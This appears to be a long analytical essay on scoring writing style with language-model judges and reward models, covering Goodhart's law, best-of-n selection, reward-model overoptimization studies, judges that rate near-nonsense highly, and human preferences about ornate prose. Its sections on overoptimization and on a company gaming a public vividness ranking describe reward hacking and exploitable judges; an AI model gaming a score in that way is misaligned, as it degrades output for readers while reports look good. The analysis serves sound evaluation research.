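A text can get a high total score despite a low mark on one criterion. In the study by Park and Han, 24 essays by four language models averaged 71.79 points out of 100, and six essays by school students averaged 53.44. Spelling and register together accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point difference, and all three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling. But for creative content, the students averaged 4.44 out of ten and the models 1.39.

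Six student essays are too few to support conclusions about students in general. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, which may have influenced their marks. But whatever the sample, when a rubric adds up the scores for its criteria, a high score on one can make up for a failure on another. This happened with the theatrical bus-lane text when style carried most of the weight.

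Averaging within a single quality causes a different problem. Imagine a speech that alternates between flat sentences of strength 1 and theatrical sentences of strength 5. Its average strength is 3, which is exactly what readers like best, although not one sentence in it has that strength. If approval of the whole speech is the average approval of its sentences, then the peaked curve gives:

average approval = 5 − (average strength − 3)² − variance of strength

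The variance, which measures how far the sentences spread around their average, is 4 here. Approval of the alternating speech is therefore 5 − 0 − 4 = 1, compared with 5 for a speech that stays at strength 3 throughout.

Real listeners don't average their reactions sentence by sentence, and they may well like some contrast between plain and vivid passages. A grader can still keep the information that is lost in an average. Sun and colleagues' segment scores do this in part. Ghafouri and Ferrara had their judge report the lowest and highest intensity in a text alongside the overall level, which would expose the alternating speech.

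### Picking the highest-scoring draft

These faults matter more once the score decides which text an audience gets. Suppose a model usually writes mild speeches: 30% of its drafts have strength 1, 40% strength 2, 20% strength 3, 8% strength 4 and 2% strength 5. With the same approval curve as before, readers give a single draft an average approval of 3.24. Across such drafts, score and approval correlate at 0.64, so someone who checked the score on the model's ordinary output would find it quite useful.

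The system now writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a draft of strength 5 is the chance that at least one of the n drafts has that strength, which is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The same reasoning gives the chances for the other strengths, and from these the average results follow:

| Number of drafts | Chance that the chosen draft has strength 5 | Average strength of the chosen draft | Average approval |
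|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.12 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 8% | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 16 | 28% | 4.09 | 3.35 |
| 64 | 73% | 4.72 | 1.82 |
| 256 | 99% | 4.99 | 1.02 |

Selecting the most vivid draft helps when there are only a few to choose from. Most drafts are too flat, so the most vivid of four is usually an improvement, and four is the best number in this example. With 16 drafts, nearly all of the gain is gone. With 64, readers would much prefer the first draft the system wrote to the one it selected.

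The exaggeration comes from how the system selects drafts, not from the model's writing ability. In about four out of five cases, a set of 16 drafts contains a speech of strength 3, and the system rejects it for a stronger one. Selecting from the same drafts by readers' approval would give an average of 4.97.

The figures depend on the invented mix of strengths. If the model never wrote anything above strength 3, selection by vividness would do no harm, however many drafts it made. If theatrical drafts were more common, the harm would appear with fewer drafts. In general, selection makes rare texts common, and checking typical texts reveals little about how good the rare ones are.

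### Goodhart's law

The British monetary economist Charles Goodhart described this problem at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, long before anyone graded text with language models. He proposed that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" in a recollection that a blog on central banking reposted as *goodharts law* (2018).

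These regularities linked measures of the money supply to the wider economy. Central banks had chosen some of these measures as targets, and the links then broke down. Goodhart accepts that the upheavals of 1973 and 1974, including the oil shock and the jump in inflation, would have weakened them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that had become targets, a difference the oil shock alone doesn't explain.

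*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Likewise, the correlation of 0.64 between score and approval is real, but it depends on the model writing its usual mixture of drafts and nobody selecting among them.

People often credit the better-known version of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'* examined the growth of audits in British universities. Those audits dealt less with students' education than with the arrangements universities made to provide it. Similarly, a vividness score measures a speaker's use of metaphor but not whether the audience understands the subject any better.

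The popular version of Goodhart's law is catchier than the original but fits this example less well. It suggests that a measure stops being useful as soon as it becomes a target, yet selecting among four drafts by vividness improves the result. Goodhart's original wording refers to "pressure", and selecting among 64 drafts applies more pressure than selecting among four.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pursuing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The peaked curve leads to the strong form. If approval instead stayed at 5 for every strength above 3, selecting among hundreds of drafts would waste computing power but not give readers a worse text.

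### Which kind of Goodhart effect is it?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. According to the paper, these often occur together. Each implies something different about style scores.

#### Regressional: selecting for error

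Selecting the text with the highest score produces a regressional effect. Because the score is an imperfect measure, the selection is based partly on quality and partly on errors in the text's favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

This certainly happens with style scores, because model judges and trained scorers make mistakes. But ordinary random error can't explain why the best-scoring text would be worse than an average one. If quality and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, are independent and the error averages zero, then:

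expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. A larger E shrinks that fraction but never makes it negative, so a higher score still brings higher quality, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters because the outcome depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove. A scorer that occasionally gives nonsense a huge mark can do harm even if it is almost always accurate, since a search through enough drafts will find the nonsense.

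#### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal effects occur when selection pushes texts into a range where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one version in which someone assumes a simple relationship because it is roughly right there. Their example is a simple curve that omits higher-order terms because these are small in the observed range.

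The peaked approval curve is an exact example of this. Its squared term bends it downward, but a straight line fits strengths 1 to 3 well enough that the bend is easy to miss. Selection then favours strengths 4 and 5, where the bend matters most. In the terms of *Embedded Agency*, typical outputs are safe, but optimizing too hard takes one "out of the realm of the typical".

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a sudden change of regime, in which different rules apply beyond some boundary. Quintilian's speakers who raised a laugh without meaning to may have crossed such a boundary, since their hyperbole impressed the audience up to a point and then made it laugh at them. Telling a sudden change from a gradual decline would require ratings of texts on both sides of the supposed boundary, but either would make the highest-scoring text a bad choice.

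#### Causal: adding the sign without its cause

In human talks, comparisons may go with clarity because a speaker who understands a subject well can both explain it clearly and think of an apt comparison. Ordering a model to add comparisons adds this sign of understanding without improving the understanding itself. This is a causal effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this version metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades to raise them.

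GPT-3.5's speech on triangulated categories, with its string of unhelpful metaphors, looks like a case of metric manipulation. But if metric manipulation were the only problem, adding metaphors would make no difference to a speech's quality. For them to make it worse, there must be another cause, such as the metaphors replacing facts or tiring the audience.

#### Adversarial: people who play to the score

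In adversarial cases, someone else with a different goal exploits the measure. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If models were publicly ranked by vividness, a company could try fifty prompts and submit the speeches from whichever prompt scored best, even if it didn't believe that anyone enjoys such speeches.

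The company in this example relies on the extremal effect, because it raises its score by searching for texts outside the usual range. Its motive explains why it searches so hard, but exaggeration can also occur without an adversary. The system that picked the best of 64 drafts had no motive, and its designers wanted to please their readers.

The extremal variant fits best of the four because it explains both the early gain and the later loss. Random error makes a high score less impressive than it looks. The causal and adversarial variants help explain how so much theatrical text arises.

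### Evidence from reward models

The rise and fall in the table of drafts comes from an invented curve, but experiments have found the same shape. The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use their predictions as the reward when training a language model.

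Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the "gold" standard. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce the results. They then optimized a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold score changed.

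The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. This happened both when the researchers picked the best of n answers and when they used reinforcement learning. For the best of n, a simple formula described the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

In this formula, d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The constant α reflects the initial benefit of selection, and β reflects how fast the benefit wears off. The gold score peaks when d equals α/(2β), and once d passes α/β, the score is lower than it would be without selection.

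Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than it sounds because d grows slowly, from about 1.4 for 16 answers to 3.2 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its usual writing.

A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, stayed more reliable under selection. A larger language model did not help in the same way. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This suggests that a more capable language model won't make up for a poor score, although two sizes are weak evidence.

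Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, which they illustrate with the length of answers. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, the reward model learns that length is good, and optimization keeps making answers longer after this stops improving them. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Metaphors and filler words could easily be overused in the same way, since they are also easy to detect and often appropriate in moderation.

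Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate it. Their new formula for performance under optimization explained 97 to 99% of the variation, and they also report that results can level off or get worse beyond a certain point.

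None of these experiments measured vividness or orality. They also used models in place of human readers, so they can't detect errors that the gold-standard model shares with the models that imitate it. If the gold-standard model overrated theatrical wording, its scores would keep rising while the speeches got worse.

### When Goodhart's law adds nothing

A score can be a poor guide to quality even before anyone uses it to select texts. If a collection contains equal numbers of texts at each of the five strengths, score and approval are uncorrelated from the start. Goodhart's law doesn't explain this, because there is no correlation for selection to break. The score is not a valid measure of what readers want, even if it measures strength accurately.

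With the mostly mild drafts, the correlation between score and approval is 0.64 before selection, but selection eliminates it. When the system picks from 64 drafts, nearly all the winners have strength 4 or 5, and among those, higher scores go with lower approval. Here the law does explain why a score that passed a fair test failed in use.

By this standard, the public-speaking benchmark's results are not a Goodhart effect. Sun and colleagues used their scorers to describe finished speeches, not to pick drafts or train the speech-writing models, so the vividness score can't have caused GPT-3.5's theatrical style. Some other reward in GPT-3.5's training may have encouraged it, but the benchmark results are not evidence either way.

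If a score only describes texts, it may be a sufficient remedy to label it a measure of the style's strength and show the figures for human speakers next to it. But a label does not affect a program that uses the score to select drafts or train a model, so in those cases the score itself has to fall when the style becomes excessive.

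## Do current model judges reward theatrical wording?

The scorers in the public-speaking benchmark measured only how strong a style was, so they could not mark a speech down for excess. A general-purpose language model asked to rate a text's quality could lower its mark for theatrical wording. The evidence that such judges do this is mixed, and even some fairly recent models have given high marks to wording that barely makes sense.

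### High marks for near-nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 news agency report in The Star, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. He started with a plain scene of three short sentences, in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote many increasingly far-fetched versions of it, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

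One of the most extreme versions has an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" (an eschaton is the end of the world), followed by "Photons whispering prayers". It no longer mentions the man, the street or the camera, yet the model rated it highly. Heilig found that the models consistently gave such nonsense higher ratings, even with their "reasoning" features switched on. The report doesn't give the scores or the number of runs, so the size of the effect and any difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are unclear.

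The photons resemble the bus lane that was "a roaring river of speed", but are more exaggerated. They have personification and atmosphere but explain nothing. However, the vocabulary in these rewrites gets more ornate as the text makes less sense. The high ratings suggest that the loss of sense did little to lower the scores, but we can't tell from them which kind of word raised the scores. The models may also have read the fragments as experimental poetry, where nobody expects a plot, and a question about "literary quality" encourages that reading. A judge might rate the same line very differently in a report to a town council.

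Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that he asked the models to evaluate. The nonsense could make their verdicts more or less favorable, so ornament doesn't always help.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model might also have picked up the phrases from published discussion of his work. A judge that has learned to recognise a few famous examples can still overrate new ones, so repeat tests should use newly written sentences.

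Henry Shevlin, who took no part in Heilig's experiments, is an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He agrees that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment. But he told the agency it was "not clear" to him that humans are so different, and he argues that almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. Giving the same sentences to human readers would test whether they respond differently, but The Star mentions no such comparison.

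Even if people share the weakness, it does more damage in an automatic judge that chooses from thousands of drafts, because the selection favours whatever the judge overrates. Shevlin similarly worries that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", such as peer review at academic journals that use language models to assess submissions. Heilig adds that companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work during development, so a tendency to reward nonsense could pass from one version to the next, and he says his tests found this happening.

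### "More creative" and "better"

Model judges can make cruder errors when asked about a single stylistic trait than when asked about quality, as Heilig's models were. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) discovered this while studying something else. They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive training stages. Each family starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

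The researchers used every version as a judge of very short stories. They first checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Each judge saw 60 such pairs, in both display orders, and the researchers recorded the probability that it would answer A or B. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the intact story.

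| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" (%) | Asked which is "better" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95 | 100 |
| OLMo-2, after SFT | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47 | 98 |
| OLMo-2, final | 48 | 98 |
| Zephyr, base | 88 | 97 |
| Zephyr, after SFT | 13 | 88 |
| Zephyr, after DPO (final) | 40 | 98 |

Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity but passed when asked which story was better. Most of the failing judges tended to answer "A" regardless of which text came first. Zephyr's SFT version instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so it was answering the question.

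The word "creative" caused the failure. Putting the question in the chat format that the two SFT models had learned hardly changed the results. The original "better" question was ungrammatical ("The more better response"), but both SFT judges also passed when the grammar was corrected.

Nik Khah and Bahreini think Zephyr's SFT judge treated "creative" as "unusual", regardless of quality. "Vivid" could fail in the same way. Scrambling a theatrical speech leaves every metaphor, intensifier and filler in place, so a judge that responds to striking words could score it just as highly. The study did not test "vivid", so this is an inference from "creative". But in a similar case from the public-speaking benchmark, Llama 2-Chat-70B's ranking of orality barely matched the students' ranking.

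These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each. A much larger judge may well recognise scrambled text, whatever question it is asked. Checking is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. Anyone who plans to ask a judge which text is "more vivid" can first ask it to choose between a vivid text and a scrambled copy of it.

Asking which text is "better" doesn't solve the problem of exaggeration, though, because a judge could prefer the roaring river to a scrambled version of it and still prefer it to the cup of coffee. The researchers also paired each story with an intact story written for a different prompt. When asked which was better, the judges chose the story that answered the prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. They were much worse at noticing that an intact text was out of place than at noticing damage. Theatrical wording,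 such as the popping cork at a public meeting about buses, is often out of place in this way.

A judge that fails on scrambled words can still make sensible choices between other texts. When judging creativity, Zephyr's SFT judge chose a story about a silver pitcher over one that repeated its prompt and broke off mid-sentence. But in another pair, it chose a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153".

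#### Length and predictability

Training also changed how much length affected the judges' choices. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how strongly a judge's choice depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two stories' lengths. For the creativity question, this figure rose from 0.005 to 0.108 between the base and final versions of OLMo-2, and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. If the logarithm is natural, a story twice as long as the other gains about 7 percentage points with the final OLMo-2 judge and about 14 with the final Zephyr judge. Comparisons and fillers usually make a text longer, so a theatrical rewrite could win partly on length. But when asked which story was better, OLMo-2's judges favoured shorter stories, especially after training. Only Zephyr's judges favoured longer stories on both questions.

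The study's main question was whether training teaches a judge to prefer predictable writing. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed how they judged stories. The researchers' best estimate is that training increased no judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as 1 percentage point when the question was which story was better. The data allow for an increase of up to about 5 points in the pairs that differed most.

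That is reassuring about one kind of bias, but theatrical wording can itself be predictable. In a follow-up, the researchers told Zephyr to write stories that it would give a probability of less than 10%. Measured with another model, these stories were no less predictable than Zephyr's ordinary ones. The researchers think Zephyr wrote melodrama, with "apocalypses, last calls, hidden rooms". A check for surprising wording would miss this kind of exaggeration.

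### How often judges agree with people

Larger judges also do poorly on questions of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models share people's preferences between texts without obvious faults. Twenty language models responded to prompts for 51 kinds of writing, from poems to speech transcripts. A filter removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. In each of the benchmark's 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

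Fourteen language models then chose between the texts in each pair. On average they agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but the models differed widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs. With 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would seldom land more than 3 points from 50%, so guessing does not explain this score. Claude 4 Opus reached 61.0%, OpenAI's o3 reached 48.1%, and the lowest score was 46.4%. Models that reason before they answer had no consistent advantage, which fits Heilig's finding that reasoning did not eliminate models' preference for nonsense. All fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

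The results for promotional and communication writing are the most relevant here, because this group includes speeches, advertisements and slogans. In Chinese, all fourteen judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, from 28.0% for o3 to 47.5% for Doubao-1.5-Pro. Random guessing would score about 50%, so o3 seems to have tended to choose the texts the annotators liked less. A preference for exaggerated writing would explain that, but so would other things, and the benchmark can't test this explanation because it doesn't record which texts exaggerate. In English, twelve of the fourteen judges scored above 50% on the same group.

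The annotators and the model judges also followed different instructions. The annotators had eight hours of training and detailed guidelines. One guideline was to give a low score to writing with inappropriately technical words, such as "quantum" in a text unrelated to science. Heilig's "cryptographic hash" would probably count as inappropriately technical. The models were told to choose based on creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a theatrical text can appear to have plenty of all three. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the prompt, and giving the models the annotators' guidelines would show how much.

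Length may also have had an effect. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English, the preferred texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

*Beyond Correctness* also tests seven reward models. The four that output a score directly averaged 52.7%, but this average is uncertain because two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The abstract reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but this is the English score of a single model. The other two models of this type scored between 50 and 63%.

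*Literary Language Mashup* (2026) also compares language models with human judges, using short stories and very short fiction. Agreement was below 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, and it concludes that the models can give a useful first opinion but can't replace human judges.

### What judges respond to in good prose

If judges mainly rewarded colourful words, replacing them with plainer ones should lower a text's score a lot. Moëll (2026) tested this in *What is Good?* on five passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. He weakened each passage in one respect at a time, for example by replacing "spiteful" with "mean" in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, and then in every respect at once. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored each version in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored each version once. The originals scored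 9 or 10 out of 10, and the table shows how many points the weakened versions lost on average.

| Change to the passage | Loss with DeepSeek R1 | Loss with QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No metaphors, sensory details or concrete images | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

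On average, simplifying the sentence structure lowered DeepSeek R1's scores five times as much as removing the imagery did. This is good evidence against the suspicion that model judges mainly reward imagery, which is what a vividness checklist counts. The effects differed greatly between authors, however. A generic voice lowered the Woolf passage's score by 5.7 points and the Orwell passage's by only 0.4.

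DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often listed "precise vocabulary" as a strength, yet making the vocabulary plainer changed its scores the least. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor guide to what affected its score. The explanation may credit a speech's metaphors when something else raised the score, or contain a sober-sounding reason for scoring a theatrical text highly.

Moëll's experiment removes style from masterpieces, so it doesn't test how judges score ordinary prose with exaggeration added. It measures the left side of the peaked approval curve, while theatrical texts lie on the right. A judge could take half a point off a Woolf passage stripped of its imagery and still give three extra points to a text about a bus lane when imagery is added.

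Fame may also have kept the scores from falling. In a related test, DeepSeek R1's reasoning named the author or work for four of five literary texts. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) notes that the meaning readers find in creative work depends partly on who they think wrote it. A famous name may affect a model's scores similarly.

To get around this, Moëll wrote new passages in the styles of five well-known authors. Over five runs, DeepSeek R1 gave the originals an average of 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. The imitation of Morrison, in which a barn remembers and its beams hold screams, averaged 9.0. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, a novelist known for understatement, averaged 5.8. A judge that rewarded intensity more than control would produce this pattern. But Moëll wrote only one passage for each author, and the Ishiguro imitation may simply have been worse.

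Simpler sentences were among the changes that lowered scores most, yet the public-speaking benchmark counts simple sentence structure as a mark of good spoken style. A judge that rates literary quality may therefore mark a speech down for being easy to follow by ear, while a judge that rates orality may give the same speech extra points for every "you know". Neither rating measures how well the speech would work for a live audience.

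Judges don't automatically favour the way models write, either. *SAGE* (2026) scores stories on three layers of literary interpretation, and stories by language models came out below pulp fiction on all three. They did relatively well at conveying emotion and worse on cultural and philosophical depth. An earlier paper on the same framework, also called *SAGE* (2026), has language models do the scoring and uses 20 stories by open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. The low scores are weak evidence about theatrical wording, because pulp fiction isn't known for restraint.

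### Does a panel of judges help?

Using several judges is a common precaution. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three model judges in Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark with 900 page transitions from children's books. A system receives one page and a description of what should happen next, then produces the next page's illustration, its narration and a spoken line for a character. The judges score the narration from 1 to 10 on how well it fits the information about the book, continues from the previous page, meets the stated conditions, and matches the meaning of the real next page.

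None of the four criteria covers length or overdone wording, so a narration could include everything required, add ornament and still satisfy them all. A judge might penalize the ornament anyway, but the criteria give it no clear basis for doing so.

Hyeon and colleagues average the three scores so that no single judge has too much influence. Suppose that each judge's error has two independent parts, one that all judges share and one that is its own. With k judges, the average then has an error variance of:

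shared variance + individual variance / k

If the judges' shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 4, the total error variance is 8 for one judge, about 5.3 for the average of three, and about 4.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding judges almost eliminates the individual errors but doesn't reduce the shared one, so if all the judges reward theatrical wording, the panel will too.

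It is unclear how similar model judges' tastes are. In Moëll's study, rankings of 30 texts by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, which come from different model families, had a correlation of 0.805. But the texts ranged from the work of Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts, so any two competent judges should largely agree on them. Testing whether judges make the same mistakes would be more informative.

Hyeon and colleagues treat their judges' scores as "diagnostic rather than substitutes for human evaluation". Their human evaluation supported broad comparisons between systems but not fine distinctions in the ranking.

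### Changing one device at a time

None of these experiments isolates vividness or orality. Heilig changed the vocabulary and the sense together, Nik Khah and Bahreini destroyed the word order, and Moëll removed imagery without testing the effect of too much. WritingPreferenceBench compares whole texts that differ in many ways. There are reasons to suspect that judges reward theatrical wording, but these studies don't show how much one more metaphor, intensifier or "you know" adds to a score.

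Judges can evidently detect excess when asked about intensity, as Ghafouri and Ferrara's test with the post about a new job showed. But they didn't ask the judge which version was best, and a judge may identify a text as overdone and still rate it highly for quality.

A direct test could start from the well-judged bus-lane text, which describes six minutes as a cup of coffee. One set of copies would add one, two, four or eight metaphors, a second set would add intensifiers, and a third would add fillers. All copies would keep the same facts. Because additions make a text longer, each copy would be paired with a version padded to the same length with plain words. Judges would see each pair in both orders and say separately which text is more vivid and which is better for a named audience.

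The first answer should keep rising as the number of devices grows, since more metaphors arguably make a text more vivid. The second should rise and then fall, perhaps at a different number of devices for a school class than for a council meeting. People from those audiences would have to read the same copies. Without their answers, a high score from the judge for eight metaphors would show only that its preferences differ from the researchers'.

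## Do human readers prefer restraint?

A penalty for exaggeration makes sense only if exaggeration harms readers or listeners. The peaked approval curve was based on the assumption that it does, but experiments with human readers only partly support this. Many people enjoy sentimental writing, at least in fiction, but emotional or emphatic wording can still make them trust an author less or follow the reasoning less well.

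### Sentimental stories that people enjoy

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) defines kitsch as work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. It evokes emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as love or nostalgia, and presents its subject in a familiar way that takes no effort to recognise. Kitsch overlaps with exaggeration, but a story can also be sentimental in restrained language.

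To find out whether readers notice kitsch in machine-written fiction, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to its premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one of the human stories, a drunk man sits on a park bench and sips from a bottle in his jacket when nobody is looking. In GPT-4o's version, a bereaved father clutches a stuffed lion while the memory of the accident is "a raw, jagged knife twisting deeper with every breath".

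In a pilot study, 60 people read pairs of stories without knowing where they came from and picked the kitschier one. They chose the AI story 50.7% of the time, close to chance, but their written definitions showed that they understood "kitsch" differently. Some took it to mean sentimental, others badly written, and others quirky.

In the main study, 101 participants chose the definition of kitsch closest to their own, then judged which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. This time, they chose the AI story as kitschier in 59.5% of judgments. The last two columns of the table are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between story pairs.

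| What "kitsch" meant to the participant | Participants | Called the AI story kitschier (%) | Enjoyed the AI story more after calling it kitschier (%) | Enjoyed the AI story more after calling the human story kitschier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1 | 63.8 | 50.0 |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 90.7 |
| Quirky or niche | 27 | 42.2 | 71.9 | 64.1 |

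Participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of all comparisons. The first row is the most relevant to a penalty. People who took kitsch to mean emotional charge nearly always found more of it in the AI story, but they usually enjoyed that story more. The apparent exception in the "bad art" row is almost circular, because someone who defines kitsch as bad art will naturally apply the word to the story they liked less.

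Klinge and colleagues suggest that readers may like the AI stories because they are kitschy. They also argue that training on human preferences pushes models toward kitsch, since it rewards whatever people like. The experiment is consistent with kitsch explaining readers' preference but can't confirm it, because the AI stories probably differed from the human ones in other ways, such as how neatly they ended. GPT-4o's story about a bereaved father ends with him resolving to change his life. The study also used only one model, from 2024, and ten pairs of stories.

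Readers often welcome strong emotion in short fiction, so the result may not apply to a report on a bus lane. Each participant also read only a few stories in a single session, which would not show whether a reader who enjoys the first image of a jagged knife is tired of such images by the fiftieth.

Human ratings collected to build a penalty could have the same problem as the pilot study, where different definitions of kitsch cancelled out. If raters are asked which of two speeches is "more exaggerated", some may take this to mean too emotional and others factually overstated, so their answers could cancel out too.

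### What experts and lay readers want

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that trained writers are less tolerant of overdone prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author.

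The writers and 131 college-educated lay readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing that some came from a model. No writer judged their own work. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided its preference. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, and the lay readers in 44.0%. The lay readers' result is within the margin of error of an even split, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistently preferring AI writing.

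In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Experts now preferred the model's passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs, and lay readers in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think that fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrases and "overly ornamental language" that had helped experts recognise the prompted models' work. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, the experts had objected to faults in the prose that more training can fix.

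The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers tended to reward passages that flowed well, were well organised or were easy to follow. They also called passages moving, powerful or beautiful, usually without explaining why. They seem to have minded difficulty more than excess. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them.

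Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and how an image contributed to the theme. They praised tone that the passage justified and criticised affected voices, repetition and overwriting. A penalty for exaggeration is meant to capture roughly these judgements.

But the experts did not always prefer restraint. When the fine-tuned model imitated the novelist Marilynne Robinson, it wrote of an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". An expert preferred this passage to the human writer's and admired the rhythm of its repeated phrases. A lay reader called it "very poetic". A penalty for every ornate phrase would have lowered the passage's score.

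Experts also agreed with one another more than lay readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for lay readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to recruit experts. Low agreement can also mean that lay readers like different things. If so, a majority vote of five doesn't describe any one reader very well, and a model trained on such votes would learn a taste that few people have.

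The experts' standards were not entirely stable either. After the researchers revealed which passages came from a model, one writer admitted having looked "primarily for just readability", the lay readers' main criterion.

### Does emotional wording make an argument more convincing?

Enjoyment matters less when the text is meant to persuade or inform. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o make emotional arguments calmer and calm ones more emotional. Raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for similarity in content to the originals, so the tone was almost all that had changed.

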